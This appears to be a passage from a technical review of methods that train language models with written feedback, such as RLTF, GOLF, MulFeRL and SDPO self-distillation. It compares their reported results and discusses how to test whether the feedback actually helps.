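where $A$ is the advantage. If the revision was good, the model becomes more likely to write it straight after reading the problem. The revision prompt therefore tells the model to write a fresh solution and not to mention the critique. Otherwise the model would learn to thank a critic that isn't there.

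The choice of baseline for $A$ matters. GRPO would use the average reward of the revisions. If the model writes eight revisions and each has a 90% chance of being right, all eight are right with probability $0.9^8$, or 43%. When that happens, every reward equals the average and the group produces no update, even if most of the first answers were wrong. This becomes more frequent as the comments improve.

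Song and colleagues subtract the average reward of the first answers instead. If two of the eight first answers are right, that average is 0.25. The table compares the advantages.

| Revisions that succeed | Subtracting the revisions' average | Subtracting the first answers' average |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0 for each | +0.75 for each |
| Seven | +0.125 for each success, −0.875 for the failure | +0.75 for each success, −0.25 for the failure |
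| None | 0 for each | −0.25 for each |

When the baseline is the first answers' average reward, the updates mostly reinforce good revisions. They shrink as the first answers improve, and stop once all the first answers and revisions are correct.

The revisions also come from the wrong distribution. The model wrote $y_1$ after reading $x_1$, but the update changes what it writes after $x_0$. An exact correction multiplies each answer's contribution to the update by the ratio $\pi(y_1 \mid x_0) / \pi(y_1 \mid x_1)$. If each token is 10% less probable without the comment, the ratio for an answer of 1,000 tokens is $0.9^{1000}$, or about $10^{-46}$. On AIME problems, the researchers measured an average log ratio of 142 per answer, or a factor of about $10^{62}$. With weights this extreme, a few answers would determine the whole update.

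They therefore leave the ratio out. The update is no longer an exact estimate of how to increase $J_{\text{single}}$, but training was more stable and results were better than when they kept the ratio and limited its size. Imitating only the correct revisions, as Scheurer and colleagues' method does, also gave worse results. It amounts to setting $A$ to 1 for a correct revision and 0 for a wrong one, so the model learns nothing from failed revisions.

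### Predicting the comment

RLTF's other method, Feedback Modeling, revives Weston's idea. It adds a loss for failing to predict the critic's words:

$$\ell = -\log \pi_\theta\big(c_0 \mid x_0, y_0\big)$$

The prompt contains the problem and the answer, with an instruction to write a critique. Training raises the probability of each token of the real critique, and ordinary two-turn reinforcement learning continues alongside it. In the cubes example, the critique gives the sum of 54,872 and 1,969 as 56,841. A model that predicts this must do the addition correctly. The same weights produce both critiques and answers, so the model's answers may improve too.

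Unlike the reward, the loss for predicting critiques is informative even when every attempt fails, because each failure comes with a critique to predict. In a simplified mathematical model of early training, Song and colleagues show that if a share $\varepsilon$ of attempts succeed, estimating the direction of even one component of the reward-based update takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ attempts. For a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 tries, that means about 1,000 attempts.

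A model that can predict critiques can also criticise its own answers after training. On Knights and Knaves and a set of mathematics problems, repeated self-criticism improved the trained model's answers, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

Klissarov and colleagues also trained their student to predict the teacher's comments without showing it the reference solution. Afterwards, it did better by criticising its own answers than a student did with a teacher that had the solution. This is surprising because the teacher had more information, but learning to predict the comments may have improved the student's answers as well as its criticism.

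### What RLTF achieved

Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with comments from Qwen3-235B, which has about 30 times as many parameters. The table shows how often the model's first answer was right without comments. The puzzles include finding the shortest path through a grid and, in Binary Matrix, finding the distance from each cell to the nearest zero. For mathematics, the researchers used two training sets, DAPO-17K and the generally harder DeepMath-103K.

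| Test | Before training | GRPO, one turn | GRPO, two turns | Trained on revisions | Trained to predict comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500, after DAPO-17K | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, after DeepMath-103K | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
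| AIME 2024, after DAPO-17K | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, after DeepMath-103K | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

On Knights and Knaves and Shortest Path, both methods more than doubled GRPO's score. These gains are far too large to be chance, since the sampling error on each 200-problem test is two to three points.

The Shortest Path result also shows how a score alone can leave a model stuck. With one-turn GRPO, the model learned to answer "infeasible" to every grid. Some grids have no path, so this answer sometimes earns a reward, and GRPO makes no update when every attempt in a group gives the same answer. Unlike a score, a comment can point out that a particular move is allowed.

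The gains in mathematics were much smaller. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the score rose from 5.8% to 8.8%, or less than one extra problem solved on average. The puzzle tests closely resemble the training puzzles, while the mathematics tests come from different sources, and the researchers think this explains much of the difference.

Binary Matrix is an exception to the claim that two-turn GRPO barely helps first answers. Two-turn GRPO raised first-answer accuracy on this task to 95.0%, and RLTF added less than three points. The untrained model solved 0.1% of these problems, so over 99% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success. A few lucky early successes may therefore determine whether a run improves at all, which may partly explain the large difference between one-turn and two-turn GRPO.

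The researchers also tested writing, scored from 1 to 10. For short stories, GRPO raised the score from 4.20 to 6.83, while training on revisions raised it to 8.80 and predicting comments raised it to 8.40. Feedback Descent, which improves the prompt without changing the weights, raised the story score to 8.25 but left Knights and Knaves at 5.5%. Evidently, a better prompt can describe what makes a good story, but it can't give a small model the skill to work through a logic puzzle.

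### Using comments to find better attempts

Comments can also help a model find a successful attempt, which ordinary reinforcement learning can then make more likely. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) uses critiques to revise failed answers and adds the revisions to training. Later methods focus on problems where every attempt has failed.

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced GOLF, which puts several failed answers and their critiques into one prompt. One attempt may have the right approach and another the right calculation, so the model can combine them in a revision. If every answer in the original group fails but a revision succeeds, GOLF replaces one of the failures with that revision. In a group of eight, this raises the average reward from 0 to 0.125, so the revision gets an advantage of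 0.875 and each remaining failure gets −0.125. Without the replacement, all eight advantages would be 0.

Like RLTF, GOLF must handle revisions that are improbable without the comments. It replaces each token's probability ratio $u$ with $u/(u+0.1)$. Ratios of 1 and 0.01 become about 0.91 and 0.09, which shrinks a hundredfold difference to tenfold, so the improbable tokens still contribute to learning.

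On five tests of chat and writing, GOLF raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 24.3 to 50.2, compared with 40.9 for Critique-GRPO. With Qwen3-8B, its lead over the best alternative was only about two points. A method that used only scores needed about 2.2 times as many training steps as GOLF. But GOLF generates a second group of answers at each step. If the other method used groups of the same size, GOLF would generate only about 10% fewer answers in total, before counting the computation needed for the critiques.

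Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MulFeRL*, ask for comments only when all eight attempts at a problem fail. A critic summarises what went wrong, and the model makes eight new attempts with that comment in the prompt, for up to two rounds. What happens next depends on the new attempts:

- If some succeed, GRPO compares them with the failures as usual.
- If all succeed, GRPO would produce no update, so the method compares them with the failed attempts from the previous round.
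- If all fail again after the last round, the model learns nothing from that problem.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with MulFeRL averaged 68.4% on eight mathematics and science tests without receiving comments during the tests, compared with 61.2% for GRPO. During training, the comment stays in the prompt when the model learns from the new attempts. In Song and colleagues' puzzles, this kind of training mostly improved revisions, so it isn't clear why it improved first answers so much here. MulFeRL also generates up to three times as many attempts per problem, and the comparison matched the number of training steps but not the amount of computation.

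Exploration methods are also useful where a failure can have several causes. *More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to recommend products. Such a model might suggest finance books to a fan of fantasy novels, or novels they have already read. The reward is low either way, but the remedies are different. A second language model plays the customer, using past ratings and reviews, and explains what is wrong with each suggestion. The recommender then tries again, and GRPO trains it on both the original and revised suggestions. The simulated customer isn't needed after training.

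In these methods, a wrong comment at worst wastes an attempt, because the reward depends on what the real customer chose next or whether the answer was correct. Training a model to predict comments is riskier, because the model learns to reproduce false statements along with true ones.

### Separating the comment from the coach

Song and colleagues tested whether the content of the comments mattered by replacing each one with a sentence telling the model only whether its previous answer was correct. The model still got a second attempt and still trained on its revisions. It did worse than with full comments on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500, so the gain didn't come just from trying again.

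But the full comments came from a much larger model, which could include its own solutions in them. In the published Shortest Path example, the larger model listed every square on a route to the destination. The small model could turn that list into the answer without finding the mistake on its own, and training it on the result is close to training it on the larger model's answers. The researchers didn't compare RLTF with training directly on those answers, so their results don't show whether the larger model's comments are better than its worked solutions.

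Li and colleagues varied the source of the feedback. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with several methods, including RLTF's comment prediction, and averaged each method's scores over the same eight tests. GRPO without a critic averaged 61.2%.

| Critic | RLTF, predicting comments | MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model | 58.4% | 61.3% |
| The untrained version of the same model | 59.7% | 65.6% |
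| GPT-4o-mini | 62.4% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 68.4% |

RLTF beat GRPO only with the stronger critics, and by less than two points. With Qwen2.5-7B as the learner and GPT-4o as the critic, it scored 39.1%, compared with GRPO's 39.6%. These figures come from the paper introducing a competing method, which may have been tuned more carefully than RLTF. Still, the results are much closer to RLTF's modest results in mathematics than to its large gains on puzzles.

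MulFeRL did better than GRPO even when the critic was an untrained version of the model itself, so a stronger critic isn't always necessary. To measure what the comments themselves contribute, a developer should try a critic no stronger than the learner. Such a critic can still have information the learner lacks, as in Klissarov and colleagues' work, where the teacher was given the solution.

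## Training the model to match itself after reading the feedback

In RL from Text Feedback, the model reads a comment, writes a revision and learns from the revision. A model that has read an error message can also go back through its first answer and compute, at every word, what it would now be likely to write instead. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method based on this idea, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the word probabilities of another, the teacher. In SDPO, the teacher is the same model after it has read the feedback.

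### Scoring the same answer twice

For a programming problem, SDPO works as follows:

1. The model writes several programs without help.
2. The system runs them and collects the output, such as an error message and the input that caused it.
3. For each failed program, the system writes a second prompt. It contains the problem, the output, a correct program from the same group if there is one, and a request to solve the original problem.
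4. The model goes through its failed program again after reading this prompt. It writes nothing new, and only computes the probabilities of the possible next tokens at each position. In this role it is the self-teacher.
5. An update moves the ordinary model's probabilities towards those of the self-teacher.

The loss is the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\Big)$$

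Here $x$ is the problem, $f$ the feedback and $y_{<t}$ the answer up to token $t$. The bar in $\bar\theta$ marks weights that the update treats as fixed. Otherwise training could also lower the loss by making the self-teacher ignore the feedback.

The gradient of this loss is a policy gradient in which every possible next token $v$ has its own advantage:

$$A_t(v) = \ln \frac{\pi_{\bar\theta}(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

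Take the rating function that divides by zero when the list is empty. After the loop, the model has to begin line 5. These made-up numbers show how the error message might change its choice:

| Next token | Ordinary model | Self-teacher | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 0.40 | 0.02 | −3.0 |
| `if` | 0.30 | 0.90 | +1.1 |
| All others together | 0.30 | 0.08 | −1.3 |

The model wrote `return`, which gets an advantage of $\ln(0.02/0.40) = -3.0$. The token `if`, which could begin a check for an empty list, becomes more probable even though the model didn't write it. The error message barely changes the token probabilities in the loop above, so the advantages there are close to 0.

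GRPO would assign a single advantage to the whole program, including the correct loop, and that advantage would be 0 if every program in the group failed. With SDPO, the model can still learn from the error messages in that case.

The self-teacher shares its weights with the model in training, so errors can compound. When the self-teacher always used the latest weights, training eventually diverged, and accuracy never exceeded 36.1%. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a self-teacher frozen at the starting weights and about 50% with one whose weights changed slowly.

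### What the original experiments found

Hübotter and colleagues ran their main test on 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many answers.

The researchers also varied what the self-teacher read. The table shows the model's accuracy after 60 training steps.

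| Text given to the self-teacher | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Output from running the program | 39.9% |
| A correct program from the same group | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed program | 44.5% |

Using the program output along with the correct programs raised the score by 5.7 points over using the correct programs alone, but the output on its own did no better than GRPO's final 41.2%. Including the failed program in the prompt made the self-teacher more likely to repeat it.

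SDPO depends on the model's ability to use the feedback it reads. SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO on the small Qwen2.5-1.5B. Hübotter and colleagues also warn that a model may learn nothing from uninformative or misleading feedback.

SDPO can also train on a single problem until it finds a solution. On nine very hard problems, it succeeded 53.2% of the time within 2,750 attempts. Sampling independent attempts from the untrained model succeeded 41.5% of the time, and continuing one long conversation that included the feedback succeeded 35.6% of the time. The researchers had left out problems that none of the three methods solved. The developer can keep the solution and discard the new weights, so it doesn't matter if the model becomes worse at other problems.

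### Correcting one step in a long session

Cursor, which trained its Composer model on users' reactions, used a more targeted version for Composer 2.5 in May 2026. A coding session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the final reward gives little indication of which step went wrong. *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a model that calls a nonexistent tool, gets a "Tool not found" error, then makes hundreds of valid calls and may still finish the task. If the session has a positive advantage, ordinary reinforcement learning makes the bad call more probable along with everything else the model did.

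Cursor instead inserts a short hint just before the mistake, in this case a reminder that lists the available tools. With the hint in its context, the model gives the missing tool a lower probability and a valid replacement a higher one. Training moves the model without the hint towards these probabilities for that turn only, while the usual reward still applies to the whole session. Cursor also used this technique to improve the model's coding style and communication.

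A list of available tools is a favourable case for self-distillation because it is accurate, short and directly relevant to the model's next choice. However, the post doesn't compare the results with the same training minus the hints. Composer 2.5 also trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, so its overall improvement doesn't show how much the hints helped.

### When matching the self-teacher raises the reward

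These methods assume that the self-teacher is worth imitating. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) states this as the condition that the teacher with feedback must earn at least as much reward on average as the student without it.

But a teacher can meet this condition and still teach the student badly. If the self-teacher has read that the answer to a mathematics problem is 42, it can correctly write "42" immediately. A student that learns to answer immediately will often be wrong, because it hasn't read the solution.

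Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, describe a teacher for which matching would work. If the reward $R(y)$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this ideal teacher gives each answer the probability

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_\theta(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and $\beta$ controls how far the teacher moves from the student. If the student is right 20% of the time and $\beta = 1$, the teacher is right about 40% of the time. It roughly doubles the probability of every right answer and lowers that of every wrong answer by the same factor. It doesn't otherwise prefer short answers or confident ones.

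For this teacher, $\ln(\pi_\theta/\pi^*) = \ln Z - R/\beta$. The term $\ln Z$ is the same for every answer, so it acts as a baseline and averages to zero in the gradient. This leaves the ordinary policy gradient divided by $\beta$, so a small step towards the teacher raises the expected reward. A step towards a real self-teacher is not guaranteed to do so, because reading a solution or an error message can change the style and length of the teacher's answers as well as their accuracy.

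Adhinarta and colleagues compared the training updates from SDPO and GRPO with the GRPO update for problems outside the training set. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they conflict. On Qwen3-8B, GRPO's training update scored +0.12 and SDPO's scored −0.17. SDPO's updates varied very little between runs, so they consistently pointed in an unhelpful direction. On Qwen3-14B, SDPO's score was too uncertain to distinguish from 0.

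### New problems and other subjects

In the LiveCodeBench comparison, Hübotter and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same 131 problems. They held back half of each problem's test cases during training, so the results show whether the model wrote programs that only fit the tests it had seen, but not whether it can solve a new problem.

Adhinarta and colleagues trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half. They ran each method four times for 200 steps. The table shows the change in percentage points.

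| Model | GRPO, new problems | SDPO, new problems | SDPO, training problems with new test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +17.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 | +16.7 |

SDPO had learned to solve the training problems, and its programs usually passed the hidden test cases too, but this didn't help it with other problems. Half of the benchmark is only about 65 problems, so a fall of 2.5 points is fewer than two problems. GRPO's lead in all three models and the large fall in Olmo are stronger evidence against SDPO.

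GRPO also improved mostly on problems it had trained on. On Qwen3-8B, it gained about 21 points on those problems' hidden test cases, compared with 3.7 on new problems, so the original 41.2% overstates what GRPO can do on new problems as well. Which method is ahead also depends on the length of training. SDPO led on the training problems after 80 steps, roughly where the original comparison stopped, but GRPO overtook it on both Qwen models after about 160.

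SDPO training on science questions also lowered accuracy on other tasks. When Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry, it reached 77.7% accuracy in that subject with SDPO and 68.9% with GRPO. But its average accuracy on three other sciences and a tool-use test fell by 16.6 points with SDPO and rose by 1.6 with GRPO. SDPO training on biology, physics or materials science lowered accuracy elsewhere by 7.1 to 12.8 points. Training on tool use was the exception, as accuracy elsewhere rose by 0.9 points with SDPO and fell by 2.1 with GRPO.

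Hübotter and colleagues had looked for this kind of damage and found little. After training on code, their SDPO model's average score on tests of instruction following, writing and general knowledge fell from 43.5 to 42.4, a slightly smaller drop than GRPO's. They used a different training subject and different tests, so both results can be right. But *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) also finds that GRPO generalises better, and that SDPO deteriorates when a model trains on one subject after another.

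### Whether the text made the difference

An improvement after self-distillation doesn't prove that the model learned from the text. Zhao and colleagues' On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), which appeared at almost the same time as SDPO, gives the self-teacher a worked solution to a mathematics problem. "On-policy" means that the student learns from answers it wrote itself. OPSD also runs the self-teacher in Qwen3's thinking mode, while the student answers directly. In thinking mode, the model writes a long passage of reasoning before it answers.

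To separate the two, Adhinarta and colleagues either removed the solution or replaced it with one for a different problem. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, in its direct mode, correctly answered problems from three mathematics competitions. It scored 19.3% before training.

| What the self-teacher read | Self-teacher in thinking mode | Self-teacher in direct mode |
|---|---|---|
| The right solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
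| The solution to another problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |

The gain depended on the thinking mode, not on the solution. The students had learned to reason at length when they were supposed to answer directly, and many wrote the marker that closes a thinking passage. Reasoning at length is useful, but the model could already do it in thinking mode.

In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) found the same pattern at three model sizes. Students whose self-teacher saw only the problem scored 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points higher than students whose self-teacher also saw the solution, although the 1.4-point difference could be due to chance.

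The right text can still help. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen model improved by 1.8 points without a solution, 1.7 with a wrong answer and 3.1 with a polished solution. The polished solution's 1.3-point advantage over no solution was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six kinds of text tested. In SmolLM3-3B, a complete record of the reasoning added 2.0 points halfway through training, but by the end every version scored below the untrained model.

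When the student and the self-teacher both use thinking mode, the method often makes the model worse. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) report in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* that average accuracy across three Qwen models fell from 53.5% to 50.7% in this setting. In their longer runs, on mathematics and code, accuracy generally declined as training continued.

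All these controls used worked solutions or answers. An error message differs because it describes what a particular attempt did. Barnes (2026), in *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, tested SDPO with this kind of feedback on kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The feedback reported whether a kernel compiled and was correct, and how fast it ran. After training with this feedback, 26.3% of attempts produced kernels that were both correct and faster than the reference, compared with 30.4% after self-distillation without it.

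The version with feedback did worse in all three runs, by three to five points. But there were only five tasks, and its scores ranged from 18.8% to 35.6%, so the experiment is better evidence that feedback didn't help than that it did harm. Training also achieved little without feedback. In the run with a published starting score, the model rose from 37.5% to 38.8% without feedback and fell to 35.6% with it. Barnes suggests that the written feedback was redundant because measured speed already provides a detailed score.

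Other experiments are more favourable to feedback. In Hübotter and colleagues' comparison, program output added 5.7 points, but the model was tested on problems it had trained on. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on users' follow-up messages, which is also a form of self-distillation, and this worked better with conversations selected for feedback than with random ones. The gain was small, but reusing training problems can't explain it, because the scores came from a test of general instructions.

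### Losing the habit of reconsidering

Hübotter and colleagues considered SDPO's shorter answers an advantage. On science and tool-use questions, its answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. In one chemistry example, the SDPO model chose the right answer in 764 tokens, while the GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and chose the wrong one.

For models that rely on long reasoning, shorter answers can mean less checking. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five such models with a self-teacher that had read the solutions. All five got worse at competition mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by 6.4 percentage points, from 37.2% to 30.8%, while the least affected model lost 0.8 points.

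The damage appeared when the models could reason at length. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models matched or beat the originals, but with 32,000 or more they usually did worse. Giving the self-teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the whole solution.

A self-teacher that has the solution is unlikely to write "wait" or "maybe". Suppose the student gives "Wait" a probability of 0.20 just after making a mistake, and the self-teacher gives it 0.02. The advantage is $\ln(0.02/0.20) = -2.3$, so training makes the student less likely to write a word that might have started a correction. Kaur and colleagues found that such words received negative advantages, and that the trained models checked their work, backtracked and expressed doubt less often, even relative to the length of their answers.

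They also separated the effect of showing the larger model the solution from the effect of distillation. Learning from a larger model that saw only the problem raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the larger model also saw the solution, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell to 35.0%.

It is less certain that the missing words caused the lower accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that the self-teacher discouraged words of reconsideration both in a setup that improved the student and in one that made it worse. Reducing the training pressure on those words barely changed how often the student used them. Their disappearance may therefore be a symptom of a broader change in how the model reasons.

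### Finding the mistake before correcting it

SDPO relies on the self-teacher's probabilities changing at the point where the answer goes wrong. This may not happen even when the self-teacher has the solution. Qiu and Agarwal selected problems that an 8-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 12 attempts. When given the solution, the model solved 58.6% of them. But when models with the solution were asked whether a partial answer was correct so far, they recognised only 13.0% to 25.5% of the flawed ones, depending on model size.

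Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*. To find a mistake, a model has to compare the answer with the solution and work out where they differ. It can't do this while rescoring, because it only computes the next token's probability at each position. In their tests, giving the self-teacher a worked solution hardly changed its probabilities at known errors.

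They address this by writing a critique first, then rescoring the answer with the critique in context. With critiques from GPT-5.2, the probabilities changed at the errors, making the faulty text less likely. On logic puzzles, a word such as "Wait" or "But" became the most likely next token at 23.9% of positions just after an error, compared with 4.9% when the self-teacher had only the solution. This suggests that feedback that locates a mistake can be more useful to a self-teacher than the solution.

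The critic has to be able to find the mistake. GPT-5.2 quoted a sentence close to a real error in 57% to 67% of the wrong answers, while Qwen3-1.7B did so in only about 20% of its own. Qwen3-1.7B's critiques also changed the probabilities much less. A developer without a better critic would therefore gain less from this repair.

Other repairs limit when or how strongly the self-teacher affects training:

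- Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages with GRPO's. This helped their smallest model but slightly reduced results on larger ones.
- *I-SDPO* (2026) uses self-distillation mainly while every attempt at a problem fails, which is when GRPO has nothing to learn from. Once some attempts succeed, it relies on the reward. It averaged 70.31% on science questions, 4.57 points above SDPO, but its experiments used one model and one benchmark.
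- *DemoPSD* (2026) adjusts the training according to how much the student and the self-teacher disagree. On unfamiliar chemistry questions, SDPO's accuracy fell from an early 40.45% to 28.62%. DemoPSD's accuracy on unfamiliar science questions stayed stable, and it finished 7.91 points above SDPO on average.

Adhinarta and colleagues tested only the original SDPO and OPSD, so their negative results don't show whether these repairs work or whether there is value in Cursor's method, which keeps the ordinary reward and changes only selected turns.

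### Testing whether the feedback helped

A developer needs several training runs that are identical except for what the self-teacher reads:

| Training run | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| True feedback | Feedback on another problem | The content of the feedback |
| Feedback on another problem | The problem alone | The effect of any extra text |
| The problem alone | The untrained model | Distillation itself, including a change of mode |
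| True feedback | GRPO | Whether the method is worth using |

In Adhinarta and colleagues' test of Qwen3-8B with a thinking self-teacher, giving the teacher the right solution raised accuracy by 13.8 points, and giving it another problem's solution raised accuracy by 13.9. The content of the solution therefore made little or no difference. The run where the teacher sees only the problem is also a good check on the set-up. If the student and the self-teacher have the same weights, prompt and mode, their probabilities are identical and the student has nothing to learn, so an early gain in that run means that something else differs between them.

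The test problems should be new, and some should come from another subject. It helps to include problems published after the model's training data ends, because a model may remember older ones even if they were held back. Robert and Qader (2026) note in *One Symptom, Three Levers* that some models can complete half of the 2024 AIME questions from memory.

Both methods should get the same amount of compute, and training should continue long enough to show whether an early lead lasts. Counting only generated answers can understate the compute self-distillation uses, because it has to process each answer again. Robert and Qader cite a measurement of 20.6 seconds for an OPSD step and 11.2 for a GRPO step. If SDPO had the same ratio, needing a quarter as many answers would cut the time by only about half. Hübotter and colleagues measured a much smaller overhead, since generating long answers takes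 far longer than rescoring them. Because the overhead varies, a developer should measure the time directly.

Repeated runs with different random seeds are necessary because the benchmarks are small. One question in a 30-question competition is worth 3.3 points, and the scores of two sets of answers from the same model can differ by as much as 15 points. The test should also include models from more than one family. Robert and Qader report that even random rewards can raise the scores of Qwen models, but not those of Llama or OLMo models.

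Average accuracy can also hide a loss of variety. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each of ten problems, while another always solves five of them and never solves the rest. Both average 50%, but with eight attempts at each problem, the first will almost certainly solve all ten, while the second will still solve only five. Testers should therefore report how many problems the model solves in several attempts and how many different solutions it finds. On LiveCodeBench, Adhinarta and colleagues found that SDPO left Qwen3-14B with fewer distinct programs per training problem than GRPO did.
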